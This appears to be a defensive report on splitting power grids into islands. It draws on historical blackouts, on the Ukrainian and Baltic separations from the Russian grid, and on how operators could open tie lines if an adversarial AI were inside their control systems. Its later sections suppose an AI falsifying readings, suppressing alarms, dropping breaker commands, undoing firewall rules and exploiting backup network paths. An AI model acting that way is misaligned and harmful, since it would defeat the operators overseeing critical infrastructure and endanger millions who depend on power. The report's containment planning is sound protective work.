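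An AI in a widely used vendor's software could be inside all 13 islands before the first tie line opened, and each island would then have to deal with it without power from its neighbours.

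## What happened when grids split without a plan

Nobody has tried splitting a grid into Stockton's islands, but large grids have broken apart by accident several times since 1965. Some of the resulting islands kept running, and others lost power within seconds.

### The north-eastern United States, 1965

On the evening of 9 November 1965, a relay near Niagara Falls disconnected one of five lines carrying hydroelectric power north towards Toronto. The line had no fault, but the relay's setting was too low for the flows that had since become normal. The other four overloaded and disconnected within three seconds. About 1,500 megawatts that had been heading north then surged into New York State, overloaded the lines there and pulled generators out of step.

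The region broke into islands, and most of them had too little generation to keep running. About 30 million people lost power, some for as long as 13 hours. Maine separated from the rest of New England and kept its supply.

New York City's grid lasted a little over ten minutes. During that time, Long Island's operators tried and failed to save their own system by separating it from the city's. Long Island had been sending power to the city, so it should have had generation to spare. It probably separated too late, when frequency and voltage had already fallen so far that its generators were close to disconnecting.

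### The north-eastern United States and Ontario, 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began when three high-voltage lines near Cleveland, Ohio, sagged into trees and disconnected between 15:05 and 15:41. The local operators didn't realise how serious the problem was, because their alarm software had failed. They could probably have stopped the blackout there by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. It was too late for that once another major line overloaded and disconnected just before 16:06.

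Power that had been flowing to Ohio and Michigan from the south took a much longer route, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. At about 16:10:36 the lines along that route began to disconnect in quick succession. The north-east separated from the rest of the Eastern Interconnection as one large island, without enough generation to meet its demand, and then broke into smaller ones. Within about seven minutes of the Ohio line's failure, more than 500 generating units had shut down. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that the blackout affected 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand.

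Most of New England kept power, as did Canada's Maritime provinces. New England had been exporting roughly 600 megawatts to New York, so it had a small surplus when the lines between them opened. Generators can usually correct a surplus of that size by reducing their output. The south-western corner of Connecticut stayed connected to New York for about a minute longer and lost power.

New York State's grid also split, roughly into east and west. The eastern part, which included New York City, was badly short of generation and collapsed. The western part had the large hydroelectric stations at Niagara and on the St Lawrence River, and some of Ontario's hydroelectric stations stayed connected to it. Relays shed load until demand fell to what these stations could supply, and about half the load in the western part stayed on.

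The power swings also weakened with distance, and areas with many high-voltage lines absorbed them better. But nobody planned the boundaries that saved New England and western New York; the lines happened to open in places that left each area with enough generation.

### Italy, 2003

Six weeks later, at about 3 a.m. on 28 September, a line carrying power through Switzerland to Italy flashed over to a tree and disconnected. A second Swiss line picked up much of its load, which it could safely carry for only about 15 minutes. Ten minutes after the first line failed, the Swiss operators phoned Italy and asked it to import 300 megawatts less. Italy did, but the cut was not enough, and the second line failed 24 minutes after the first. Italy's remaining links to the continent then opened within about 12 seconds.

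When the grid split, Italy was importing more than 6,000 megawatts, nearly a quarter of its demand at that hour. Relays cut off pumps and customers, which might have prevented a blackout if the country's own power stations had kept running. But about 20 large stations disconnected before the frequency fell to the level at which they were allowed to do so. Two and a half minutes after the split, the whole country except Sardinia had lost power.

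Bialek (2024) counts seven blackouts in five countries in 2003 and reports that the operators involved blamed one another. All seven began in transmission networks that had enough generation and were not under stress beforehand. Planners therefore can't assume that a grid will split only when they already expect trouble.

### Continental Europe, 2006 and 2021

On 4 November 2006, a German transmission company, E.ON Netz, switched off a line over a river so that a ship could pass underneath. This pushed more power onto other lines. At 22:10:11 its operators, too rushed to check the effect with the neighbouring company, changed the connections at a substation to relieve one of those lines. According to the timeline in doc.surf's *2006 European blackout*, that line disconnected two seconds later. By 22:10:28 the continental grid had split into three.

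The western island was short of about 9,000 megawatts, or 5% of its generation, and the south-eastern island about 800. More than 15 million households lost power, according to the *Interim Report* (2006) by UCTE, then the association of continental grid operators. But load shedding and reserves worked, and frequency in both islands returned to normal within about 20 minutes, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems.

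The north-eastern island had about 10,000 megawatts too much generation. Wind farms there disconnected automatically as frequency rose, which reduced the surplus. They then reconnected automatically while operators, who had no control over them, were still trying to reduce generation. All three islands survived, and the companies had rejoined them within about 40 minutes.

The grid split again on 8 January 2021. At the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia, a connection between two busbars (the heavy conductors that a substation's lines attach to) opened automatically, and power moved to neighbouring lines and overloaded them. The first line failed at 14:04:48.9 and the grid separated at 14:05:08.6, less than 20 seconds later, according to Modern Power Systems. *The systems and processes worked correctly* (Bos, 2021) reports that the north-western part was short of roughly 6,000 megawatts and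 that its frequency dipped to 49.745 hertz. Large industrial customers in France and Italy, which had contracts to stop using power in an emergency, disconnected automatically. *How BiH, Croatia, Serbia TSOs reconnected two grid regions of Continental Europe* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2021) reports that the split lasted about an hour and cut off 233 megawatts of supply to customers.

According to CEENERGYNEWS, the official investigators thought operators had handled the 2021 split better than the 2006 one, partly because of lessons and EU rules that came out of the earlier split. That seems fair, but the operators also had an easier job in 2021, because the power shortage was smaller and fell on an island that included most of the continent.

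### Spain and Portugal, 2025

On 28 April 2025 the Iberian peninsula had plenty of generation and was exporting power. It blacked out because voltage rose too high, the first blackout of this kind in Europe, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

Voltage rises when a grid has more reactive power than its equipment absorbs. Long lines add to the surplus when they carry little electricity and consume reactive power when they carry a lot. Power stations can absorb the surplus. Spanish rules required conventional stations to adjust how much they absorbed as voltage changed. Solar and wind farms instead absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when a solar farm reduced its output, it also absorbed less and voltage went up.

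In the half hour before the blackout, power swung back and forth across the grid in two separate episodes. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports, switched in extra lines, and set the direct-current link between the countries to carry a constant amount of power. These steps stopped the swings but left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised voltage. While voltage was low during the swings, the Spanish operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. Staff had to reconnect them manually, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use.

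Voltage then began to climb as large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation that had been absorbing reactive power. Plants near Badajoz producing 727 megawatts disconnected 19 seconds later, and plants producing another 928 megawatts followed within two seconds. Each loss left less equipment absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose and more plants disconnected.

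Spain's safety margins for high voltage were thin. Its main grid was allowed to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while most of Europe stops at 420, and some power stations had to stay connected only up to 435. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds that relays at some plants acted at voltages the plants were supposed to withstand, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, has an interest in where the blame falls. Its *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) stresses that conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have and that other plants disconnected improperly. ENTSO-E's panel found both problems too, but also listed the manually operated reactors and the wide voltage range as causes.

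Spain was exporting about 1,500 megawatts at 12:32:00. As it lost generation, it began to import power, and by 12:33:19.6 it was drawing 4,609 megawatts from France through the alternating-current lines, according to Red Eléctrica. By then the peninsula was falling out of step with the rest of Europe. Its link to Morocco disconnected at 12:33:20.5. Out-of-step relays disconnected the alternating-current lines to France a second later, about five seconds after the first Badajoz plant had gone offline.

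### Why the separated peninsula still failed

The relays had cut the connection to France, but the high voltage that was disconnecting power stations was inside the peninsula. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but made the voltage problem worse, because lines carry less power when relays cut off customers, and that raises the voltage.

*The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reproduced this sequence in a simulation. As the model shed load, voltage rose until the last ten renewable plants and eight conventional generating units disconnected. When the researchers removed the plants' overvoltage relays, none of the plants disconnected. Voltage rises more slowly in the model than in Spain's actual blackout, so the simulation is better evidence for the mechanism than for the timing.

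The direct-current link added to the shortage. It carries whatever power its controls specify, regardless of frequency, and the operators had set it to send 1,000 megawatts to France, so it kept exporting while the peninsula was running out of generation. Load shedding may also have disconnected some generation, because a relay that cuts off a neighbourhood also cuts off the solar panels on its roofs. ENTSO-E's panel wants future load-shedding schemes to avoid this.

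The power shortage kept growing after the alternating-current lines disconnected, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025). The direct-current link stopped at 12:33:24, and the whole system collapsed. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that, in the panel's simulations, even much higher inertia would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with Europe.

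The peninsula had been cut off at the same border before, on 24 July 2021, and ran alone for about an hour. ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) found that some customers lost power but the system suffered no major damage. The peninsula was importing power from France at the time, which usually makes a separation harder to withstand, so it started from a worse position than in 2025. The difference is that the trouble started on the French side in 2021 and in Spain in 2025.

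### What the splits mean for containment

The table measures time from the start of the fast final stage, when lines or power stations began to disconnect in quick succession.

| Island | Time until separation | Imbalance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City area, 1965 | Seconds for the first break-up | Shortage | Blacked out after a little over 10 minutes |
| New England and the Maritimes, 2003 | About 10 seconds | Surplus of roughly 600 MW | Mostly survived |
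| Eastern New York, 2003 | Just over 10 seconds | Large shortage | Blacked out |
| Italy, 2003 | About 12 seconds | Shortage of over 6,000 MW, nearly a quarter of demand | Blacked out after 2.5 minutes |
| Western Europe, 2006 | 15 seconds | Shortage of about 9,000 MW, or 5% | Survived, with over 15 million households cut off |
| North-eastern Europe, 2006 | 15 seconds | Surplus of about 10,000 MW | Survived |
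| South-eastern Europe, 2006 | 15 seconds | Shortage of about 800 MW | Survived |
| North-western Europe, 2021 | 20 seconds | Shortage of roughly 6,000 MW, a few per cent at most | Survived, with few customers cut off |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 5 seconds | Shortage of at least 4,600 MW, and growing | Blacked out within 3 seconds |

The 2025 separation was a success for anyone outside Spain and Portugal. France lost about 7 megawatts of demand and one nuclear plant. On the peninsula, more than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine. The out-of-step relays opened the lines without anyone having to identify the cause of the disturbance. Five months after the blackout, investigators still didn't know why most of the plants in the final wave had disconnected, so operators who had to prove that an AI was responsible before opening a tie line would act far too late.

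Portugal was on Spain's side of the separation and lost power with it, although no generation in Portugal had disconnected by 12:33:18, three seconds before the lines to France opened. Red Eléctrica says that relays could not have confined the failure to one part of the peninsula, because the network is too interconnected and nobody can coordinate overvoltage relays well enough. The French border is a convenient place to separate the grid because it is mountainous and few lines cross it. A region in the middle of a dense network has no such boundary unless its planners prepare one.

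Most of the islands that survived started close to balance or with surplus generation. That is encouraging for planned separation, but these islands only had to get through one shock. If an adversarial AI still controlled equipment inside an island, it could keep disturbing the balance after operators restored it. Wind farms caused a mild version of this problem in north-eastern Europe in 2006 just by following their automatic settings.

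In every case the last stage was too fast for operators to intervene. They had more time beforehand, about an hour in Ohio and 24 minutes in Switzerland, but used it badly or didn't know they needed it. In Spain, voltage on the main grid was still within its limits at 12:32, so operators had little reason to consider a step as drastic as leaving the European grid. Acting quickly is also risky. In 2006, German operators set off the split with a switching operation they expected to help.

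An AI that opened many breakers at once could skip the slow stage. Operators would then have to rely on relays they had set in advance, unless they had already split the grid after a warning.

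## The planned separations of Ukraine and the Baltic states from the Russian grid

Ukraine deliberately disconnected from the Russian-run grid in February 2022, and Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did the same three years later. Ukraine's grid then ran on its own for about three weeks during an invasion, and the Baltic states' grid did so for 29 hours over a weekend. Neither grid collapsed, and both then joined continental Europe's grid.

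All four countries had belonged to IPS/UPS, a synchronous area made up of Russia and other former Soviet states. *Initial analysis of the impact of the Ukrainian power grid synchronization* (Böttcher, Rydin Gorjão et al., 2022) reports that the Russian grid operator organised frequency control for the whole area. To leave, a country therefore had to open the tie lines and also learn to control frequency itself.

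### Ukraine's three-day test

In June 2017 Ukraine's grid operator, Ukrenergo, signed an agreement with continental Europe's operators that set the conditions for joining their grid. One was to modernise the software and hardware for dispatch control, according to PISM's *Synchronisation of Ukraine's and Moldova's Grids with the European Electricity System*. iclub.energy's *Ukrainian power system is fully synchronised with the European power network ENTSO-E* puts investment in the grid, IT and cybersecurity at more than €700 million over six years.

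Ukraine also had to show that it could keep its grid at 50 hertz without help. UBN's *Preparation for the synchronization of the Ukraine Power System* (2022), published a week before the first test, gives the dates as 24–26 February. The test included Moldova. Ukrenergo planned to disconnect from Russia and Belarus for 72 hours, reconnect, and repeat the test in the summer. It expected to join the European grid in 2023.

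Many experts and politicians thought this was dangerous and believed the grid could not last long alone. Coal and gas were in short supply that winter, and in November Kyiv's mayor had warned of rolling blackouts. IEEE Spectrum's *How Russia Sent Ukraine Racing Into the “Energy Eurozone”* reports that Ukrenergo's chief executive, Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, went ahead anyway. Ukrenergo opened the breakers on 24 February, and Russia invaded four hours later, according to Scientific American's *How Ukraine Unplugged from Russia and Joined Europe’s Power Grid*.

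Ukrenergo could hardly reconnect to the Russian grid after that. The government had ruled it out by the evening of 27 February, according to The Odessa Journal's *Update on the situation in the energy sector*. Ukraine's isolated operation, planned for three days, lasted 21, according to the Ministry of Energy's *Ukraine's Power Network Integration with EU ENTSO-E*.

### How Ukraine stayed in balance

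A large fall in demand helped most. Interfax-Ukraine's *Almost 1 mln users cut off from electricity supply* reports that on 13 March the energy minister put peak demand at 14,500 to 15,000 megawatts, compared with more than 20,000 in the same weather in peacetime. About 980,000 households had no power that day, but the minister said there was no need for deliberate cuts.

In *Fighting for the light* (2022), the head of the power company DTEK estimates that consumption fell by 35% because steelworks had shut down and people in the war zones were using less. An energy expert who spoke to Scientific American attributes the drop to people fleeing the country. The drop relieved the grid as a very large load-shedding programme would have, without anyone having to order one. A region that cut itself off from an AI in peacetime could not count on a similar fall in demand.

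On 27 February, nine of Ukraine's 15 nuclear reactors were producing 7,040 megawatts, about half of the remaining demand of 13,600 megawatts. Reactors suit an isolated grid in wartime because they run for many months between refuellings and their heavy turbines add a lot of inertia.

Russian troops then captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, and Ukraine had to replace the lost capacity. On 4 March the country had 23 thermal generating units running instead of 14. DTEK said Ukraine had more than 700,000 tonnes of coal in stock but couldn't always deliver it where it was needed. At one power station near damaged railways, the stock would have run a single unit for only 10 to 15 days. DTEK worked with the energy ministry on burning gas to save coal.

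Isolation also limited Ukraine's use of its power plants. The Dniester pumped-storage plant, which pumps water uphill and generates power when the water flows back down, could not operate fully until Ukraine joined the European grid. The American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine's *Energy sector of Ukraine* (2022) attributes this to the plant's possible effect on grid frequency. Starting or stopping a large pump disturbs the frequency of a small grid more than that of a continental one.

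Another disadvantage, according to IEEE Spectrum, is that separation removed a reason for Russia to leave Ukraine's power stations alone. While the two grids were joined, a blackout in Ukraine might have spread to Russia. Similarly, an AI that needed a neighbouring grid's power for the data centres it ran in might avoid causing a blackout that could spread to that grid, and opening the tie lines would remove this deterrent.

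### The emergency link to Europe

Ukrenergo asked to join the European grid on 27 February, and Moldova's operator asked the next day. ENTSO-E (2022) reports that the continental operators decided on 11 March that the conditions were met and made the connection on 16 March.

Ukraine had not finished everything on its list. The European operators relied on studies from the previous five years, added temporary safeguards for protection equipment, stability, market rules, IT and cybersecurity, and monitored the connection around the clock. Ukraine could import up to 2,000 megawatts, and the rest of Europe accepted a small risk that a blackout in Ukraine would spread west.

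Böttcher and colleagues compared the grid's frequency in the four weeks before and after the connection. The eastern and western ends of the European grid normally swing slightly against each other, and the period of this swing shortened from 7.8 seconds to about 6.9. The swing became somewhat stronger, and random fluctuations increased a little. The researchers considered the enlarged grid as stable as before, though four weeks of data provide little evidence about rare, severe disturbances.

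### What the Baltic states built first

The Baltic operators applied to join the continental grid in 2007. In May 2019 they signed a connection agreement that listed technical measures, and they aimed to join by the end of 2025. They called off an isolation test in 2019 because their governments were quarrelling, but Lithuania ran its grid in isolation in a separate test in December 2021.

The Baltic states also had to consider that Russia might disconnect them first. Russia had built transmission lines to their east and power stations in Kaliningrad, its exclave between Lithuania and Poland, so it no longer needed their grids. In 2023, the year after the invasion of Ukraine, the three countries agreed to bring their separation forward to February 2025.

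Antons Kutjuns, head of development and research at the Latvian grid operator AST, describes how far the work had progressed by then. The table uses figures from Kutjuns (2025), *Baltic Power Systems Synchronisation with Continental Europe*.

| Equipment | Planned | In service on 8 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcements to the 330-kilovolt network | 9 | 6 |
| Synchronous condensers | 9 | 6 |
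| Batteries | 280 MW | 200 MW |
| National systems for controlling frequency | 3 | 3 |
| Other critical IT and infrastructure projects | 100% | 70% in each country |

A synchronous condenser is a large spinning machine, much like a generator without a turbine. It produces no power of its own, but it adds inertia and can supply or absorb reactive power. The nine machines together store 17,100 megawatt-seconds.

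Frequency control was the only item that all three countries had finished. The new systems keep frequency steady by adjusting power stations' output, which Moscow used to do. The operators seem to have decided that they could separate with a third of the condensers missing, but not without these systems.

### Twenty-nine hours alone

In the summer of 2024, the three Baltic operators told Russia and Belarus that they would let their joint operating agreement expire on 7 February 2025, which gave Russia about six months to prepare. Kaliningrad's grid would also be isolated. OSW's *Baltic de-risking* (2025) reports that Russia had built four gas-fired plants there and had been testing isolated operation since 2019.

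The Baltic states had stopped buying Russian electricity years before the separation, and by the day itself their operators had few lines left to disconnect. Lithuania was using one of the 11 lines it once had to Belarus and three of its six lines to Kaliningrad, according to LRT's *Baltics disconnect from Russian power grid, start isolated operation* (2025). Lithuania disconnected first, followed by Latvia and Estonia, and the separation was complete at 09:09 on 8 February 2025.

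At that moment the three countries had 3,285 megawatts of demand and 3,281 megawatts of generation, a gap of about 0.1%. Their spinning machines stored 30,742 megawatt-seconds of energy, which was high partly because nearly all the region's power stations were running for the test.

If the island had then lost a 400-megawatt source, the usual formula gives the initial fall in frequency as

50 × 400 / (2 × 30,742) ≈ 0.33 hertz per second

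If nothing else responded, frequency would have reached 49.2 hertz in about 2.5 seconds. *Power System Analysis during Fast Desynchronization from Synchronous Area* (Deltuva, Lukočius and colleagues, 2023) simulates a similar three-part grid in which load shedding starts at that level. If all six condensers were running, they would have provided roughly 11,400 of the megawatt-seconds. Without them, frequency would have fallen by 0.52 hertz per second and reached 49.2 hertz in about 1.5 seconds. The extra second helps because batteries can respond that quickly.

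Deltuva and colleagues recommend that an island have at least 25 megawatt-seconds of stored energy for each megawatt it might suddenly lose. By that rule, the Baltic island could have lost about 1,230 megawatts at once. But the rule only limits the fall in frequency to 1 hertz per second, and at that rate frequency drops from 50 to 49.2 hertz in 0.8 seconds. The researchers also recommend that no single source in the island exceed 300 megawatts.

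On Saturday the operators switched generators on and off and watched how frequency responded. Switchgear Magazine's *Estonian, Latvian, and Lithuanian Power Systems Successfully Synchronised With Continental Europe* reports a deviation of 0.4 hertz at noon, half the difference between 50 and 49.2 hertz. During the tests, a generating unit at Elektrėnai in Lithuania disconnected unexpectedly. Customers did not lose power, and AST's *Frequency stability tests in the Baltic countries have been successful* describes the failure as an extra test.

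The operators tested voltage on Sunday morning, when demand was about 3,200 megawatts and generation about 2,800, according to AST's *Baltic System Operators Conduct Planned Voltage Deviation Tests*. The other 400 megawatts presumably came through undersea cables, since Interfax (2025) reports that links to Finland and Sweden helped supply the isolated Baltic grid. These cables use direct current, which can carry power between grids that aren't synchronized.

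The Baltic states were therefore electrically separate but not self-sufficient. That arrangement could also be useful against an AI, because a region could import power over a direct-current cable without importing its neighbour's frequency swings. But if the AI controlled the far end of the cable, it could stop the flow, and the region would have to cope with a loss like the one in the calculation.

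The operators kept some of the cables' capacity free as a reserve in case a large generator failed, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *Energy Security at a Cost*. They went ahead with the separation even though damage on 25 December had put one of the two cables between Estonia and Finland out of service.

The Baltic states joined the continental grid at 14:05 on Sunday through Lithuania's overhead line to Poland. The connection began as a trial. It became permanent in November 2025, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Energy's *Continental European TSOs announce completion of synchronisation project* (2025).

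### Control rooms and data links

Under the old agreement, the Baltic operators had to follow technical limits that Moscow set and coordinate power flows with it. After the separation, they controlled frequency from their own national centres, including Lithuania's System Control and Data Security Centre in Vilnius. OSW reports that Moscow no longer has access to information about how the Baltic states manage their grids.

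Much less public detail is available about how they ended that access. AST's *Estonian, Latvian, and Lithuanian Power Systems Disconnected from Russian IPS/UPS System* gives the minute of the electrical separation but does not mention data links. The case is therefore much better evidence about opening tie lines than about isolating control networks.

The Baltic operators also stayed connected to one another. They coordinated frequency control among the three centres throughout the weekend, so an AI in one centre might have had a route to the other two.

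In each Baltic country, 30% of the other critical IT and infrastructure projects were unfinished when it disconnected from the Russian grid, though most of that work was done by the end of the year. Europe's operators also connected Ukraine while some measures were unfinished. This was a reasonable risk when the main danger was a hostile government across the border. A region worried about an AI in its control systems should finish any remaining network security work before the condensers.

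### Costs and prices since the separation

The Baltic project cost about €1.6 billion, including work in Poland, and the European Union paid 75% of it. The Council of the European Union's *Successful synchronisation of the Baltic electricity systems* (2025) puts the EU grants at more than €1.23 billion. Kutjuns puts EU co-financing for all phases, some of which continue until 2030, at €1.7 billion.

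The €1.6 billion is roughly €490,000 per megawatt of demand at the moment of separation. The microgrids that Stockton compares with large islands cost at least four times as much per megawatt. The comparison favours the Baltic project because it used existing power stations, but some of its money went on connecting to the European grid rather than on running alone.

Being ready for isolation costs money every year. The Baltic states have only one alternating-current connection to the continent, and if it fails, their grid is isolated again. They keep most of the connection's capacity free for emergencies, which leaves less for trade. FREE Policy Briefs expected trade with Poland to recover to only 150 megawatts, compared with 500 before. A second connection, Harmony Link, is due in 2030.

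Estonians pay a separate charge to keep power stations ready to run the country's grid if the connection to Europe fails. The charge will drop from 0.94 to 0.54 cents per kilowatt-hour in January 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *Elering changes cut average household bill by less than one euro* (2026). A household that uses 250 kilowatt-hours a month will then pay €1.35 a month instead of €2.35. The charge can fall because the power stations at Narva have been selling more electricity when prices are high, so they need less support.

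The Baltic states must also provide the balancing reserves that Russia used to supply. Technical problems delayed their purchases of automatic reserves, according to European Interest. Latvia's balancing costs fell significantly after it put 80 megawatts of batteries into service in autumn 2025, a Latvian official says in BB.LV's *How the Baltic States Survived the First Year After Disconnecting from BRELL* (2026). The same article reports no unplanned outages in the first year, despite damage to undersea cables.

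The separation's effect on electricity prices is harder to determine. In early November 2026, prices averaged €304 per megawatt-hour in Latvia, €295 in Lithuania and €199 in Estonia, but only €71 in Finland. Daily Baltic's *Outages and costly Central European power push Baltic prices higher* (2026) attributes the high Baltic prices to power station maintenance and high prices in Central Europe. In August, Estonia's average had been €59, down from €77 a year earlier.

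The need for reserves does have some effect on electricity prices, and can lower them as well as raise them. An analyst quoted in Daily Baltic's *Gas prices may keep Estonian electricity costs rising* (2026) says that new storage in Estonia won contracts to provide reserves across the Baltic market, which left less room for trade on the lines to Latvia. As a result, Estonia's price was lower in August because it matched Finland's more often.

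### What carries over to an AI emergency

Both separations were quick because Ukraine had been preparing for almost five years and the Baltic states for more than 15. A region that discovers an AI in its neighbour's control room would not have time to order equipment such as a synchronous condenser and wait for delivery. Preparing in advance might take less time than it took the Baltic states, because much of their work went into meeting European standards and building lines towards Poland. A region would still need its own frequency control, enough generation and reserves, and staff who have practised.

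The boundary was also unusually convenient. It followed national borders, and each country had one transmission operator, so it was already clear who would be in charge after the separation.

More importantly, the operators could trust their control systems. When the unit at Elektrėnai disconnected, they could believe the readings and expect other power stations to follow instructions. With an AI inside those systems, they could not have relied on the readings or on the stations' response. Ukraine survived physical attacks on its power stations and lines, but its dispatchers could still direct the remaining plants.

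Ukraine's timing was largely luck, because Ukrenergo had chosen the date for a test. If it had postponed the test because of the troops at the border, it would have had to separate during the invasion or stay connected to the Russian grid. This risk supports Stockton's case for separating on a warning instead of waiting for the attack. Ukraine's experience also shows why a region shouldn't plan on reconnecting after a fixed period.

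Both islands had another grid to join. Even after years of studies, Europe's operators took two weeks to admit Ukraine, and they would have more to check if an AI might have infected the joining grid. A region isolating itself from an AI might have other neighbours that use the same vendor's software. It would then have to stay isolated for longer or accept the risk of connecting to them.

Other regions with enough generation could easily copy the Baltic test without permanently leaving their grid. The Baltic operators chose a weekend, reduced the flows across the boundary, ran almost every power station and caused small failures on purpose. To prepare for an AI failure, operators would also have to cut the data links between control rooms during the test and balance supply and demand by telephone.

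## Making the cut when the control system cannot be trusted

The Baltic operators could trust the control systems they used to leave the Russian grid. If an AI had been inside those systems, an order to disconnect might have had to pass through computers the AI controlled. Each way of disconnecting depends on different equipment, some of which an AI could interfere with much more easily than the rest.

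### Opening a tie line, step by step

Suppose an operator at Southern must decide whether to open a tie line to Northern when an AI may have got into Southern's control system. The operator relies on measurements of the line's current and voltage. Transformers scale these down to levels that meters can handle, and a remote terminal unit sends the readings to the control room. An AI that altered the readings could make the line look steady while power swung back and forth along it, and the operator would see no reason to open it.

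The control-room display could also mislead the operator by omitting an alarm, showing old data or marking a closed breaker as open. The false breaker position may do the most harm, because an operator who thinks the line is already open will stop trying to open it.

When the operator clicks on the breaker, the SCADA server sends a command over the communications link to the substation. A compromised server could drop the command or delay it by ten minutes and still report success. An AI in a telecoms carrier's network could block the command on the way.

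In many modern substations, the command then reaches the breaker through a digital relay, which is a small computer. If an AI has changed the relay's software, the relay might fail to open the breaker, or might open it and close it again a moment later.

The breaker itself is mostly mechanical. A spring or compressed gas stores the energy to pull its contacts apart, and an electric coil releases that energy. The coil draws its current from the station battery, which can usually supply power for hours without its charger. If the battery is flat, the breaker stays closed even when the relay sends a trip signal.

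A worker at the substation can bypass nearly all of this. Many high-voltage breakers have a hand-operated release that works without electricity. After using it, the worker can turn a selector switch from remote to local, which on most designs blocks commands from the control room. The worker can then open a disconnect switch, which leaves a visible break in the line, and padlock it. The breaker has to open first because the disconnect switch can't safely interrupt a heavy current. Southern can do all this at its own end without Northern's help.

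### Firewall rules, switches and cables

A firewall rule is the quickest way to cut a data link and the easiest to undo, but it depends on the administrator's computer and password and on the firewall's own software. An AI that controlled any of these might delete the rule, or make it appear active while traffic continued. Even if the firewall has not been compromised, a new rule may apply only to new connections, so an AI that is already connected could stay connected until someone ends its session.

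Administrators can also disable a port on a managed switch, one they configure over the network. As with VLANs, anyone with the right password can undo this remotely. The light beside the port doesn't reliably show that the link is down, because the switch's software may control the light too.

Pulling out a cable by hand doesn't depend on software, but it works only if someone reaches the right room and chooses the right cable, and if there is no other route. Networks often have a backup path, such as a second cable or a mobile modem, and equipment can move traffic to it automatically when the first path fails. Staff who pull the main cable could therefore switch the AI to the backup without meaning to.

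### Ohio, August 2003

The alarm failure in Ohio before the 2003 blackout was an accident, but it shows how long operators can trust a faulty control system. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reports that alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy froze shortly after 14:14, about 50 minutes before the first of three power lines touched trees and failed. The system could not warn the operators that its alarms had stopped, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. They did not suspect a fault for about an hour and a half, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004).

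The server that ran the alarms failed at 14:41, and its backup failed at 14:54. Both failures automatically paged the IT staff, who did not tell the control room. The IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and its self-checks showed every process running, although the alarms were still frozen. They didn't ask the operators whether the alarms had come back, and first heard about the alarm problem at 15:42, when an operator told them.

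The remaining fix was to restart the whole system. The operators decided against it because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have left them with even less information until it finished. Operators who suspect an AI in their control system could face the same choice, and it gets harder the longer they wait.

Most of FirstEnergy's control system worked throughout. It collected valid readings, could still operate equipment, and sent accurate data to the company's neighbours. One of them, AEP, phoned at 14:32 to report that a shared line had disconnected and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for this and dismissed the report. Calls from a nuclear plant and from the regional coordinators didn't change the operators' minds either.

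An AI could suppress alarms on purpose, so operators need to check the equipment whenever a phone call contradicts the screen. They also need some instruments that bypass the control system. Most of FirstEnergy's paper charts took their data from the failed servers and drew flat lines, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed. The few charts wired directly to instruments kept working, but they mainly showed frequency, which was little help. Direct readings of the flow on each tie line would be more useful to an operator deciding whether to separate.

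### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders used the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies to open breakers and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The attacks came within 30 minutes of each other, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American power industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, counts at least 27 disconnected substations. The true number was probably higher, since one company alone reported losing 30.

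The intruders also tried to slow the recovery. They locked operators out of their workstations, erased computers, and scheduled shutdowns of the servers' backup power supplies. They disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators couldn't have closed the breakers from the control room even if they had regained access to their workstations.

Crews went to the substations instead, switched them to manual and closed the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS. The switch to manual operation also worked as network isolation, because it essentially disconnected the infected workstations and servers from the grid (Insurance Journal, 2016). Two months later the companies were still running under constraints.

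This is the best evidence so far that people can take a grid back from an intruder who controls its SCADA system. The crews closed breakers by hand to restore power, and crews could open tie lines the same way. But SANS warns that utilities with more automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. Local distribution networks are also simpler to run than a transmission grid, where a switching mistake can overload lines far away.

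SANS reports that many SCADA systems have failed temporarily without any loss of power. A distribution network keeps serving customers until something changes its state, such as an opened breaker. A distribution company that cuts its SCADA links to stop an AI can therefore expect to keep supplying most customers at first, though it will be slower to notice and fix faults.

CISA advises companies to assume in their plans that the control system "is actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". The advice was a response to an attack by people, but it also applies to an adversarial AI in a control room. A plan that begins with an order sent through SCADA doesn't follow this advice, because it relies on the control system to carry out the order.

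### Poland, December 2025

Ten years later, on 29 December 2025, attackers cut the remote control of at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. CERT Polska, the country's national cyber incident team, found in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that the attackers had damaged the remote terminal units at the farms' substations. Local grid operators could no longer communicate with the sites, but the farms kept generating electricity. The attack did not affect the stability of the national grid, and CERT Polska reports that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have affected it either.

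The farms' steady output depended partly on which equipment the attackers damaged. In two cases they also disabled digital protection relays, which could not be restarted. Such a site may still generate power, but it has lost a device that would disconnect it during a fault. An operator who has lost contact with a farm also can't reduce its output, which would matter much more with 3,000 farms than with 30.

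Many of the farms had divided their networks with VLANs. This didn't protect them, because the attackers had administrator rights on the firewall that enforced the division.

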